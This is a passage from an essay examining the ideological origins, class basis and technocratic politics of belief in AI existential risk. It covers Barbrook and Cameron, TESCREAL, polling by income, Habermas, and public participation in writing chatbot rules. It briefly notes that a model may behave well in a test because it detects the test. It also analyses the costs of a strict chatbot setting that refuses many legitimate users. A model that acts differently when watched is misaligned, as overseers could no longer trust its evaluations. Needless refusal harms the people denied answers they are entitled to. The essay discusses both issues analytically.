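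Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, of the University of Westminster, thought that radicals and conservatives both relied on technology to achieve their political goals. Radicals got the idea from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan that electronic media would take power away from big business and big government. They expected an "electronic agora" where anyone could speak without censorship. Conservatives such as Newt Gingrich expected an electronic marketplace where competition would replace monopoly. Someone who thought computers would bring freedom by themselves didn't have to choose between the agora and the marketplace. Both sides also disliked the government, the radicals because it funded the arms industry and the conservatives because it interfered with markets.

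This outlook suited the skilled workers whom Barbrook and Cameron called the "virtual class". Programmers and designers were well paid and had a lot of control over their working day, but they were on fixed-term contracts with no guarantee of further work. They couldn't challenge the market and they resented authority, so a theory that promised freedom through the market appealed to them.

The theory left out public funding. Barbrook and Cameron point out that the British government spent £17,470 on Babbage's Difference Engine, that IBM built its first programmable digital computer at the US Defense Department's request, and that the internet depended almost entirely on federal money for its first twenty years. It also left out the hobbyists who invented the personal computer and the non-unionised workers who made chips in unhealthy factories. Their harshest comparison is with Thomas Jefferson,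 a hero to both sides, who owned nearly 200 slaves. He invented a dumb waiter that brought food to his dining room so that he didn't have to face the people who had prepared it. Barbrook and Cameron see the search for AI as a similar wish for a strong and loyal slave.

Their essay combines all three of Geuss's kinds of criticism. They make an epistemic charge when they mock *Wired*'s executive editor for equating the market's invisible hand with Darwinian evolution, because the comparison presents a human arrangement as a fact of nature. They make a genetic charge when they trace the outlook to one class in one place. Barbrook stated the functional charge most plainly in Schneider's interview *Polemic Becomes Canon* (2023), where he said the ideology mobilises technology workers "behind big capital and corporations".

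In the same interview, Barbrook said that he and Cameron did no research in California for the essay because they were busy setting up a master's course. They could find out from London who had paid for the internet, so this hardly matters for that part of their account, but it matters more for what they say programmers believed, which they took from books, magazines and the internet.

Turner (2006), in *From counterculture to cyberculture*, gives a much fuller history. He follows Stewart Brand, who brought bohemian San Francisco and Silicon Valley together in 1968 in the *Whole Earth Catalog*. The catalog was a guide to tools and books that was popular with people setting up communes. Brand's circle later created the WELL, an early online discussion system, and Turner traces the same network to the launch of *Wired*. In 1995 Brand wrote in *Time* that the real legacy of the sixties generation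 was the computer revolution.

Turner's history complicates Barbrook and Cameron's account, though it is not itself a criticism of anyone's beliefs. Barbrook and Cameron explain the drift to the right partly by the defeat of the New Left, which had tried to change society through political struggle. Brand belonged to a different, more diffuse movement that had never put much faith in politics. If the computer enthusiasts came mainly from his side of the counterculture, their views changed less than those of former New Left activists would have.

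Neither history suggests that companies invented the ideology. Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider (2023) say it emerged from a many-layered internet culture and not simply from technology firms trying to strengthen their market position. The companies' gains from the ideology might still help explain why it lasted.

### From the Extropians to longtermism

Barbrook and Cameron had already noticed the Extropians and called them a cult. The Extropians were transhumanists, people who hope that technology will let them overcome ageing, disease and the limits of the human brain. In the 1990s they ran an email list whose members included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, then a graduate student.

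In her public talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026), a philosopher at the New School for Social Research in New York, follows these people into academic philosophy. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and coined the term "existential risk" in 2002. In 2003 he argued that space could support so many future people that reducing threats to their existence should be our top moral priority. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the philosopher Toby Ord was working with him by 2006.

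In 2011 Ord and William MacAskill gave the name "effective altruism" to their project of making charity do as much good as possible. In 2017 MacAskill coined "longtermism" for the view, already popular at Bostrom's institute, that protecting humanity's distant future should take priority. Effective altruists usually say they began with global poverty, inspired by an argument Peter Singer made in 1972, and turned to the distant future later. Crary says longtermism came first, and notes that Ord's and MacAskill's books on longtermism never mention transhumanism.

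Crary is right that the ideas are older than the name, since Bostrom published his several years before effective altruism existed. Her evidence that effective altruism itself came out of AI circles is weaker. Yudkowsky used the phrase in a blog post in 2007, and Ord was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009, from which Crary infers what Ord "would have been aware of". But Singer's arguments could easily lead someone to buy malaria nets without any contact with Extropians.

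Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. According to Crary, the institute received $14 million from Elon Musk and $650 million from Vitalik Buterin, a creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The investor Peter Thiel started a conference on superhuman AI with Kurzweil and Yudkowsky in 2006. Musk has called Bostrom's 2003 article "likely the most important paper ever written" and describes his own businesses as "philanthropy".

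Crary concludes from this genealogy that longtermism serves to make building AGI look like a good deed and its present harms look small. But Bostrom's argument puts reducing risk first, so on its own it gives a company no reason to build AGI and perhaps a reason not to. To justify building it, the company has to add that it will do so more safely than its rivals would. Crary's criticism works against people who add this, but not against Yudkowsky, whom she describes as the extreme case of a "doomer", because he wants governments to halt AI research.

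Crary also has arguments that don't depend on the history of these ideas. One is that longtermists add up everyone's wellbeing, which implies that an enormous population with barely tolerable lives is better than a smaller, happy one. She also doubts that language models will become agents, because agency requires the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. Language models may never be agents in this sense, but the arguments for AI risk only require them to be agents in the weaker sense that a chess program is.

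### "TESCREAL" and the billionaires' bookshelf

The best-known genealogy of this kind comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (*TESCREAL*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded). Singularitarians expect superhuman AI fairly soon, cosmists want intelligence to spread through the universe, and rationalism here means Yudkowsky's online community devoted to better reasoning.

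Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. This is a genetic claim, meaning a claim about where the values came from. Torres also makes a functional claim, that people who think they are building paradise can use that goal to justify almost anything, including neglecting people alive today.

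Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, treat TESCREAL as the latest version of the Californian Ideology. They try to show how little it values living people by dividing the 10<sup>10</sup> people who will probably be alive in the middle of this century by Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>58</sup> possible digital lives, which gives 10<sup>−48</sup>. They call the implications "genocidal".

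The division doesn't establish that, because each living person still counts for as much as each future one. The problem arises when someone multiplies the number of future lives by a change in the risk of extinction. If 10<sup>58</sup> lives depend on humanity's survival, then reducing that risk by 10<sup>−48</sup> is worth as much as saving 10<sup>10</sup> people. Anyone who accepted this could justify sacrificing everyone on Earth for a reduction in risk too small to detect.

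Geoff Boucher and Emily McAvan, literary scholars at Deakin University in Australia, mainly ask why such rich men like the socialist novelist Iain M. Banks. Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all praised or recommended his novels about the Culture, a society without money or compulsory work that superintelligent machines run for everybody's benefit. Its secret service, Special Circumstances, does nasty things to other civilisations for good ends. Boucher and McAvan think Banks meant this ironically and the billionaires missed the irony.

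They call the misreading an "imaginary resolution of real contradictions". AI may first make many people's work cheap or unnecessary, and the abundance is supposed to come afterwards. A charming picture of that abundance makes the earlier losses seem worth accepting. In Geuss's terms, this is a functional criticism of the kind that faults an ideology for masking a contradiction.

The evidence that the novels have this effect is slight. At least one executive, Dario Amodei, has cited one of them in an essay to argue that the Culture's values are a winning strategy. But Boucher and McAvan also infer from the name of Musk's family office, Excession, that he sees himself as a superior intellect manipulating the president, though he may just like the novel of that name.

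### Whether the label joins people who disagree

Brennan objects in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (*Asterisk* magazine) that Torres treats a loose collection of ideas as a single creed. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other galaxies. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths of sick children. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, and is therefore closer to Yudkowsky on policy than Andreessen is.

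In reply to the argument about tiny probabilities, Ozy Brennan also says that philosophers in these circles mostly treat it as a paradox to solve, and that people who fear AI generally expect dangerous AI within decades and think the risk is substantial. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement with Torres about priorities is a factual one about whether AI might kill everyone in 30 years, and that people who don't think so will worry more about the climate than about AI.

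Brennan grants that the label has a use, because Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will do much to determine the future. A medieval peasant would likewise think Democrats and Republicans have much in common, because both believe in elections.

Gebru and Torres could accept some of this. In a digest of their paper, Globaia notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all of the views, and that the paper's claim is about the ideologies driving the race to AGI. The movements do share founders and donors, but a common history doesn't guarantee agreement, and Catholics and Protestants have fought wars over how to interpret theirs. So Brennan's reply doesn't refute the genealogy, but it does show that a critic can't assume an engineer who tests models for security flaws shares Bostrom's views about digital people. Common funding didn't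 produce agreement either, since Yudkowsky, who once ran a conference with Thiel, now wants to shut down the AI companies' most ambitious work.

### Whether AI safety continues the Californian Ideology

Andreessen places himself in the tradition of the Californian Ideology. *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well* (Schneider, 2025) quotes him as saying that the ideology was "real and correct". Yudkowsky's relation to it is less clear.

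| | Californian Ideology | Andreessen | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will shape the future most | Information technology | AI | AI |
| What will happen if nobody interferes | Freedom | Abundance | Extinction |
| What governments should do | Keep out of the way | Interfere as little as possible | Halt the most advanced AI by treaty and enforce the halt |

Yudkowsky keeps the assumption in the first row and reverses the hope in the second. That also changes the third row, which is an important break because, in Barbrook and Cameron's account, hostility to government allowed radicals and conservatives to agree. A person who asks for a treaty also thinks that people can decide together which technologies to build, an idea the Californian Ideology excluded.

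Other parts of AI safety are closer to the original. Someone who wants a careful company to build AGI under rules that it mostly writes itself still expects engineers, not the government, to settle the future. The articles on existential risk that Bareis and colleagues reviewed also leave out money and materials, as the original did. This shared omission is better evidence of a family resemblance than anyone's membership of an email list in the 1990s.

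### What the history would have to add

Believers in the Californian Ideology said that free enterprise had created the computer industry, a historical claim that Barbrook and Cameron could contradict with the record of public spending. The AI risk belief is about what future machines will do, so no fact about the Extropians can contradict it in this way.

A belief's origins can still discredit it if the belief depends on a fault in those origins. Eugenicists, for example, ranked people by their supposed worth. If a transhumanist's plans for improving humanity rely on a similar ranking, their eugenic origins are a good reason to object to them. The fear that a machine might kill everyone does not rely on ranking people, so this objection does not apply to it.

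Fear of AI doesn't depend on longtermism either. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive, that amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Someone worried about AI who came to distrust Bostrom's enormous estimates of future lives might care less about it compared with other problems, but would have no reason to think it safer.

Some people, such as Hinton, reached the belief by other routes, and Good described an intelligence explosion three years before the *Whole Earth Catalog* appeared. To use this history against the belief itself, and not just against some of the people who hold it, a critic would have to show that the belief rests on something only the Californian circle supplied. This is the fourth premise in the test of reflective unacceptability, that the believer has no other sufficient grounds.

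This history affects how much a believer should trust her sources. She may have been impressed that institutes in Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge all warned of the same danger. If the people behind them had been reading, hiring and paying one another for years, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seemed.

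## Class position and who believes in AI risk

The people behind those institutes included several very rich men, and some critics doubt that this is a coincidence. In a 2016 article for the New York Times, Kate Crawford wrote that the people warning most loudly about superintelligence were affluent white men. She suggested that an artificially intelligent "apex predator" might be the biggest threat to them, but that people who already faced discrimination had more immediate problems. A blunter version of the argument is that people who do not fear poverty fear superintelligence instead. Chiang's essay about the strawberry fields suggests another version, that the people who own and build AI imagine it to be like themselves.

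### Mannheim and class position

The idea that people's thinking depends on their place in society owes much to Karl Mannheim, who belonged to Lukács's circle in Budapest before he became a sociologist in Germany. In *Ideology and Utopia* (1929, enlarged in 1936), he describes a boy who grows up in a village and takes its way of thinking for granted. If the boy moves to the city and adapts to life there, his relatives' opinions begin to strike him as "rural". He still asks whether they are right, but he also connects them with the life his relatives lead.

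Mannheim thought that connecting a view with a way of life does not refute it, but may show that it holds for fewer situations than people supposed. He exempted some statements from this analysis, such as "two times two is four," because nobody can tell from them who said them or when. The claim that training can give an AI system goals nobody intended is fairly close to arithmetic, since anyone with the right equipment can test it. But the claim that AI will decide the future of humanity is a view of history, which is the kind of thinking Mannheim had in mind.

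Class position can mean what someone owns, what work she does or how much she earns, and these often don't match. A plumber who owns his van and tools may earn far less than a young engineer whose only capital is some shares in her employer. Marxists care most about ownership, while pollsters usually ask about income and education.

The class thesis could be a claim about who originated the belief in AI risk, who holds it today, or who puts it ahead of other problems. Evidence for one of these claims is often irrelevant to the others.

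### Who came up with the belief

Critics are mostly right about where the movement's money comes from. Tallinn, Moskovitz, Musk, Thiel and Buterin all made their fortunes in technology and funded parts of the movement. The people who developed the arguments have more varied backgrounds. Good was a mathematician, Bostrom and Ord were academics, and Yudkowsky never attended high school.

People who work in AI safety are not a cross-section of society. Many of the field's researchers and donors are effective altruists, and most respondents to that movement's long-running surveys of itself are young, white, male and university-educated. But this may reflect who can get a job in AI safety more than who worries about AI. Most cancer specialists also come from comfortable families, but that doesn't mean only the rich worry about cancer.

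Well-off people have also started many other intellectual movements, including Marxism. Engels supported Marx with money from a Manchester cotton firm. It is more useful to compare people of the same class who disagree about AI. If owning technology companies made people fear superintelligence, Andreessen, Zuckerberg and Huang should fear it too.

Another weakness of Chiang's idea that owners who fear AI are picturing themselves is that they may be picturing their workers instead. In *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play by Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers rise up and kill almost everyone. Here too, a critic has to choose between the two explanations before looking at what an owner believes.

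The make-up of the field may affect which remedies researchers propose more than which risks they fear. People who have done well out of private companies may find it easier to think of a better training method than of public ownership. Mannheim expected this sort of narrowness, and comparing the proposals discussed by safety researchers with those discussed by trade unions could test for it.

### Who holds it

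Travis M., in *What concerns people about AI?*, asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how concerned they were about sixteen possible problems with AI. The study was for Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, which recruited the participants through its own platform. Neither household income nor the class people said they belonged to predicted their average level of concern. Of the twelve traits analysed, only being a woman and being spiritual did, and all twelve together explained just 8 per cent of the variation.

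Concern about superintelligence was slightly higher among spiritual people and had no notable correlation with income or class. The study did not list correlations below 0.15, so there may be a weaker one. Even concern about inequality caused by AI had no noticeable correlation with income, though conservatives were slightly less concerned about it.

YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asked 2,177 American adults how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race. Forty-three per cent of those with family incomes under $50,000 were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 40 per cent in the middle band and 41 per cent of those with $100,000 or more. The figure was 41 per cent for both graduates and non-graduates. The question didn't mention AI, and some people were probably thinking of nuclear weapons. But when YouGov (2025) asked about AI by name in June 2025,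 the overall figure was similar, at 43 per cent.

One result does fit the class thesis. Respondents to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), surveyed in August 2025, chose up to three likely causes of human extinction. In the top income band, 21 per cent chose robots or AI, compared with 15 per cent in the bottom band. But richer respondents chose more causes overall, about 2.2 each compared with 2.0, and were also more likely to choose nuclear war and climate change. The top band contained only 242 people, so the six-point gap could easily be chance.

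More pollsters have asked about AI in general than about extinction. Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,397 adults in March for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The survey company Verasight questioned 1,519 for its *2025 August AI Survey* (2025). Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal campaign group, commissioned Ipsos to poll workers in 2026 and gave the results first to Semafor.

| Poll | What people answered | Income under $50,000 | Highest income band |
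|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 43% | 41% (from $100,000) |
| YouGov, 2025 | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 15% | 21% (from $100,000) |
| Quinnipiac University, 2026 | Very concerned about AI | 40% | 31% (over $200,000) |
| Verasight, 2025 | Anxious about the rise of AI | 45% | 55% (over $150,000) |
| Quinnipiac University, 2026 | Very or somewhat excited about AI | 29% | 52% (over $200,000) |
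| Groundwork and Ipsos, 2026 | AI will improve my job | 19% | 40% (from $100,000) |

The first four rows, which are about fear, give mixed results on whether rich or poor people are more afraid. The last two are about hope, and they show that rich people are much more hopeful. Verasight's respondents in the top band were more anxious than those in the bottom band, but also more excited about what AI could do for their lives (52 per cent against 36 per cent). They were less likely to be neutral, perhaps because more of them use AI.

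American opinion about AI divides by class mainly over who expects to benefit. Groundwork's Alex Jacquez called his group's findings "yet another class divide", and he seems to be right about jobs, but the findings don't cover extinction. Blue-collar and white-collar workers were about equally likely to tell Quinnipiac University that AI would reduce the number of jobs overall (73 and 71 per cent).

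Evidence from outside the United States counts against the thesis. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People on lower incomes were substantially more concerned than average about AI's negative effects. The paper suggests this is because richer people trust institutions more and see AI as part of a system that works for them. That sounds plausible, though the survey alone doesn't establish it.

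A defender of the thesis can fairly object that none of these polls singles out the people the thesis is about. A family income of $100,000 might belong to a nurse married to an electrician. No pollster interviews enough billionaires to report on them separately, and none of these surveys compared people who own AI shares with people who don't. YouGov's poll comes closest, with separate figures for people who have worked in the technology industry. Of these, 43 per cent were concerned about technology ending the human race, compared with 41 per cent of all adults, and 51 per cent were unconcerned, compared with 45 per cent. Both figures were higher because fewer of them were unsure. Working in technology seems to be linked more to having an opinion than to being worried, but most people in the industry don't build AI systems.

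### Who puts it first

The claim about poverty concerns people's priorities, since a cleaner who can't pay her rent may agree that AI could kill everyone but have no time to think about it.

Hardly any voters of any class treat AI as a top issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June. Of these voters, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of all those polled, 25 per cent thought extinction likely but did not name AI as one of their top two issues.

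About 2 per cent of voters both expected extinction and put AI among their top issues. They are about a third of those who gave AI that priority, though rounding makes this figure rough. Most of the others must have different reasons, such as concern about jobs or children. The 2 per cent are about 60 people in the sample, too few to say much about their incomes.

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which messages would move people to sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from a list of eighteen, and asked which message in each set was most compelling and which was least. Of the six themes the messages covered, jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk did worst. Even among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came only fourth.

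The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, which want the public to demand action on AI, and for Blue State, a campaign agency. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious motive to make messages about it look unpersuasive. But the method only ranks messages against each other, so someone who found all eighteen alarming would still have had to call some the least compelling. A different slogan about extinction might also have done better.

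Neither study shows whether rich people are more likely than poor people to put extinction first. The participants in Travis M.'s study ranked superintelligence thirteenth of the sixteen problems, and neither that worry nor the worry about jobs varied noticeably with income. A June poll of voters by the news service The Center Square (2026), however, found more worry about losing one's job to AI among less educated people. If they fear extinction no less than others do, they may well rank it lower, as the thesis says. Pollsters could test this by asking people to rank the two worries and reporting the answers by income and wealth.

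Some evidence suggests that one fear does not displace another. In Travis M.'s data, all sixteen worries were positively correlated with one another, with an average correlation of 0.48. People who worried about superintelligence also tended to worry about jobs, inequality and surveillance. Hoes and Gilardi similarly found that reading about extinction did little to distract people from present harms.

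### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They are much closer to the people the thesis is about than any polling sample is, because they help build AI and many own shares in their employers. But it isn't obvious which class they belong to.

In Marx's terms, AI company employees who believe in AI risk are workers, since they sell their labour power and their managers decide what to train and when to release it. If that is the most important fact about them, we would expect them to act like other workers with a grievance. They would threaten to stop work if the companies ignored them, look for support among contractors and data labellers, and demand a say in decisions. The Google employees who opposed Project Maven did something like this.

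The signatories could also belong to the professional-managerial class, Barbara and John Ehrenreich's 1977 term for salaried people who do mental work and own little capital, but whose jobs give them some authority over how others live and work. Members of a profession usually defend the value of their expertise, so if the signatories belong to this class, they would probably prefer tests, standards and audits, which only people like them can carry out. Shareholdings would then make little difference to who signed.

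Mannheim was more hopeful about intellectuals. He thought they could combine the perspectives of different classes because they come from many classes and are relatively unattached to any of them. That description does not fit a safety researcher well if her savings are in her employer's shares.

If the signatories are above all part-owners, we would expect them to protect the value of their shares. Like the bakery owner, they would much rather see a slowdown that bound every company than one their own employer undertook alone. Those with the most to lose would be the least willing to sign anything likely to cost them money.

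Many of the signatories are probably all three. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright described managers and experts as occupying "contradictory" class locations, because their interests pull them towards both workers and owners. We can't tell from the number of signatures which pull was stronger. To find out, someone would have to compare the jobs, seniority and shareholdings of the signatories with those of colleagues who didn't sign.

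Money might also affect who voices fear of AI, which proponents of the thesis rarely mention. An engineer who has sold enough shares to buy a house can risk annoying her employer or asking for a slower pace, while a data labeller on a short contract can't, even if he is just as frightened. Letters like this one could therefore make fear of AI look like a concern of the well paid when the well paid are only freer to express it.

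### What a correlation would show

Suppose a future poll did find that rich people were twice as likely as poor people to expect an AI catastrophe. The reason might be that they had fewer other worries, as the thesis says, or that they read more about AI, used it more at work, or knew people who build it. If having fewer other worries is the cause, people should become less afraid of AI when they lose their jobs and more afraid when they win the lottery. If reading is the cause, the difference between rich and poor should be smaller among people who follow the same news.

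Class can also put people in a position to notice a real danger. In the 1920s, many British doctors thought coal dust was harmless, while the miners who breathed it believed it was dangerous. Belief in the danger depended heavily on class, and the miners were right. If AI engineers are more frightened than everyone else, it may be because they have seen more of how the systems behave. Someone would have to examine what the engineers saw to find out whether they were right, because the correlation between class position and fear couldn't show that alone.

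## Habermas on technocracy and the government of AI by experts

Even if AI engineers know better than anyone how dangerous their systems are, that doesn't entitle them to decide how much danger everyone else should accept. Jürgen Habermas argued in his 1968 essay "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" that modern states no longer recognised this difference between expertise and the authority to decide. He summarised the essay's themes that year in a lecture on the Yugoslav island of Korčula. His criticism of rule by experts applies well to AI safety because it doesn't depend on the experts being wrong.

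### Technical and practical questions

In the lecture, published in English as *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies*, Habermas (1968) calls a question technical when people already have a goal and want the best means to it, and practical when they have to decide which norms to live by and can give reasons for and against them. How to build a dam that holds is a technical question, while whether to flood a village for cheap electricity is a practical one. An engineer can say which houses would be under water, but she can't work out from her training whether the electricity is worth it.

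The distinction rests on another, between purposive-rational action and communicative interaction. In the first, which Habermas also calls work, someone tries to bring about a result, and the result shows whether she chose her means well. In the second, people deal with one another under norms they understand and regard as binding. A bridge's collapse shows that something was wrong with its design or construction, but a broken promise does not show that the rule of keeping promises is wrong.

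Habermas then explains why states began to confuse the two. In the nineteenth century, defenders of capitalism could describe it as free exchange between equals, with little government involvement. That defence no longer worked once governments had to step in regularly to steady the economy. Governments instead justified themselves by promising growth, secure jobs and stable incomes. Politics came to mean preventing breakdowns, which looked like a technical task.

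Habermas argues that governments don't need public discussion to solve technical problems, and that it can get in their way because people might ask why the state should maintain a system that leaves investment in private hands. He concludes that such a state needs a depoliticised public, one that occasionally chooses between teams of leaders and otherwise leaves government to them. He thinks people accept this because growth now depends on science, so the logic of technical progress seems to determine how society develops and to leave nothing to vote on.

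The charge is epistemic because people mistake a practical question for a technical one, the first error on Geuss's list. It is also functional because the mistake gives them a reason to let experts rule. The charge doesn't apply to a philosopher who privately believes that ethics is a branch of engineering, since his confusion gives nobody power, or to a general who seizes a country without claiming any expertise, since his power doesn't depend on the mistake.

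The weakest step in Habermas's argument is the claim about what the state needs, because a state may need a passive public and not get one. Habermas says that the mass media serve to keep people out of politics, but he doesn't explain why editors would do this, which is the kind of gap Rosen complained about. Habermas later asked readers to take the lecture as a reply to West German writers, such as Arnold Gehlen and Helmut Schelsky, whose accounts of technical progress he considered apologetic. Read that way, the lecture criticizes a particular justification for power and doesn't imply that every expert is an oppressor.

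### Marcuse, Feenberg and the values in a design

The essay was also a reply to Herbert Marcuse, another Frankfurt School philosopher, who had argued that technology and science could themselves be ideological. Oraldi (2023) explains in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory* that Marcuse thought a capitalist society builds technology that reinforces capitalism, and that a freer society could build a radically different kind. Habermas answered that technology is a project of the whole human species, because tools extend what bodies already do. People would want glasses to improve their sight and hammers to add to their strength under any economic system. In his view, the problem arises when people apply technical thinking to their dealings with each other.

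The philosopher Andrew Feenberg objected that Habermas's account treats technology as neutral and puts its design beyond criticism. Oraldi agrees that designs carry values but thinks Habermas can accept this, since people may share a general interest in controlling their surroundings even when a particular machine serves a particular group.

Feenberg's point is important for AI because a language model learns what counts as a good answer partly from the ratings of people whom a company hires and instructs. The engineer who picks these people helps to decide whose judgement the model will learn, even though the task looks technical. A company therefore can't keep facts and values apart just by assigning questions of fact to its engineers and questions of value to an ethics board.

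### Writing a rule for a chatbot

Making an AI system do what its designers intend is largely a technical problem, but what they should intend and who should choose the designers are practical questions. Companies face both questions when they write the rules for their models' behaviour, which Anthropic publishes as a "constitution" and OpenAI as a "Model Spec".

Suppose a company has to decide how its chatbot should answer questions about overdoses of a common painkiller. Nurses, parents and novelists ask such questions, and so do people considering suicide. Suppose also that 10,000 people ask, of whom 100 are at risk, and that the company can choose between two settings.

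| Setting | People at risk who get a full answer (out of 100) | Other people whom the chatbot refuses (out of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60 | 99 |
| Strict | 10 | 1,980 |

The strict setting withholds the details from 50 more people at risk and refuses 1,881 more of the others, or about 38 for each additional person at risk. Researchers can measure these numbers, find out whether a refusal protects anyone or only sends people to another website, and train the model to follow whichever rule the company picks. With enough work, they might build a model as protective as the strict setting that refuses only 200 of the others, which would make the choice much easier.

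But they can't measure whether 38 refusals are an acceptable trade-off. That depends on how to weigh protecting people from themselves against an adult's freedom to find things out. Another question is whether the company, a health ministry, a legislature, or perhaps the users should decide.

If the company announces that "safety testing showed the strict setting to be correct", it presents its own value judgement as a measurement. A nurse can argue with that judgement if the company instead says that it would rather refuse 38 people than help one person take an overdose.

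### Experts on extinction

O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, makes a similar complaint about AI safety as a whole in his Noema magazine essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He thinks that to speak of "alignment" is to assume the challenge is "technical rather than political". In his view, the people who build AI become "humanity's reluctant guardians" by warning of catastrophe, and they seem indispensable because they alone appear to understand the danger. This role conveniently requires huge investment, little regulation and concentrated power.

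But to become indispensable, an executive has to persuade people both that AI is dangerous and that he is one of the few who can handle it. O'Sullivan's and Crary's criticisms apply only to people who make the second claim, and Yudkowsky doesn't make it.

O'Sullivan's best example also counts against his conclusion. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been candid with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and his staff, most of the employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. O'Sullivan takes this to show that superintelligence rhetoric gives way when it clashes with capital. That seems right, but if so, Altman owed his position more to Microsoft's money and his employees' support than to his prophecies.

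Other critics use Habermas's later theory of communication, which holds that speakers who want to reach an understanding, and not just get their way, implicitly claim that what they say is true, sincere and right by shared norms. These critics conclude that warnings of extinction fail on all three counts. Their evidence is a selection of public statements, mainly by executives and British ministers, so it can't show how common the faults are. Their arguments concern the nature of minds, the speakers' financial interests and the faults of longtermism, and don't show that AI is safe.

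One of their examples does show the confusion that Habermas described. In September 2023, Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the United Nations that governments would ignore the "expert consensus" at their citizens' peril. He had just quoted the May 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". Many experts disagreed with it, so there was no consensus. But even if every AI researcher had signed, their expertise would cover only how large the risk is. What governments should put first is a practical question, on which researchers have no more authority than other citizens.

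It also matters who counts as an expert. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a community sustained by web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and whose members go on to work in companies, universities and government. They argue that its moral convictions and its claims to knowledge have fused. If so, a minister who asks these experts how likely a disaster is may also get their view of what matters most. But most young disciplines have their own meetings and prizes, so a better test of the fusion would be whether the community still treats someone as an expert when she has the same technical skills but different priorities.

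### What the public can decide

Habermas did not object to experts answering technical questions, and some questions about AI do need experts. For example, a model may behave well during a test because it has detected the test, and nobody can discover this by voting. Deciding by majority whether a safeguard works would be the opposite mistake to leaving political questions to experts.

Companies have also asked the public about the practical questions. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They wrote more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the popular statements into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with the company's own, and trained a small model on it. That model did about as well on tests of language and mathematics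 as one trained on the company's rules, and showed less social bias. Because of this work, Anthropic later added a principle about people with disabilities to the constitution of Claude, its commercial model.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to design democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people from various countries to judge possible chatbot answers, compared their judgements with its Model Spec, and changed some of the Spec's rules.

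These experiments make it hard to argue that ordinary people can't handle such questions, but they didn't give those people any control. The companies decided when to consult, whom to ask and what to do with the answers, and could have ignored all of them, whereas a jury's verdict binds the defendant.

Some advocates of AI safety make Habermas's complaint themselves. The Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause said that decisions about building powerful AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". People who want a law or an international ban are also trying to bring the question into politics. The technocracy thesis therefore has to be a criticism of particular arrangements rather than of AI safety in general.

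### Depoliticisation and the division of labour

Airline passengers are not victims of an ideology just because they don't vote on the thickness of a wing. Legislators decided that flying had to be safe and set up regulators to ensure it. Engineers work out how to achieve the goal, but the public can still reopen the question of what the goal should be, as when people who live near an airport campaign against night flights.

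To show that experts have depoliticised a decision, a critic would need to establish that it depends on values, that somebody presented it as a technical result, and that other people lost a say in it because of this. Evidence could include a company report that describes an acceptable level of risk as something its scientists discovered, or officials who dismiss residents' objections to a data centre as uninformed when the residents understood the facts and didn't want it. Her case would be weaker if the experts had laid out several options with their likely consequences and an elected body had chosen one.

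The functional half of the charge needs its own evidence, because people may put up with a rule without believing that it is technical. A researcher could tell half of a sample that engineers had calculated the painkiller rule and the other half that managers had chosen it, and then ask everyone whether the public should have a say. If both groups gave the same answers, something other than the technical label would explain why people accept the rule, perhaps that they don't care much about chatbots.

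Americans in general don't look depoliticised about AI, given how many want a pause and how much both sides spent on the 2026 elections. The depoliticisation thesis is more plausible for decisions that never reach an election, such as the rules built into a model or the conditions for releasing one.

### Amodei's embedded evaluators

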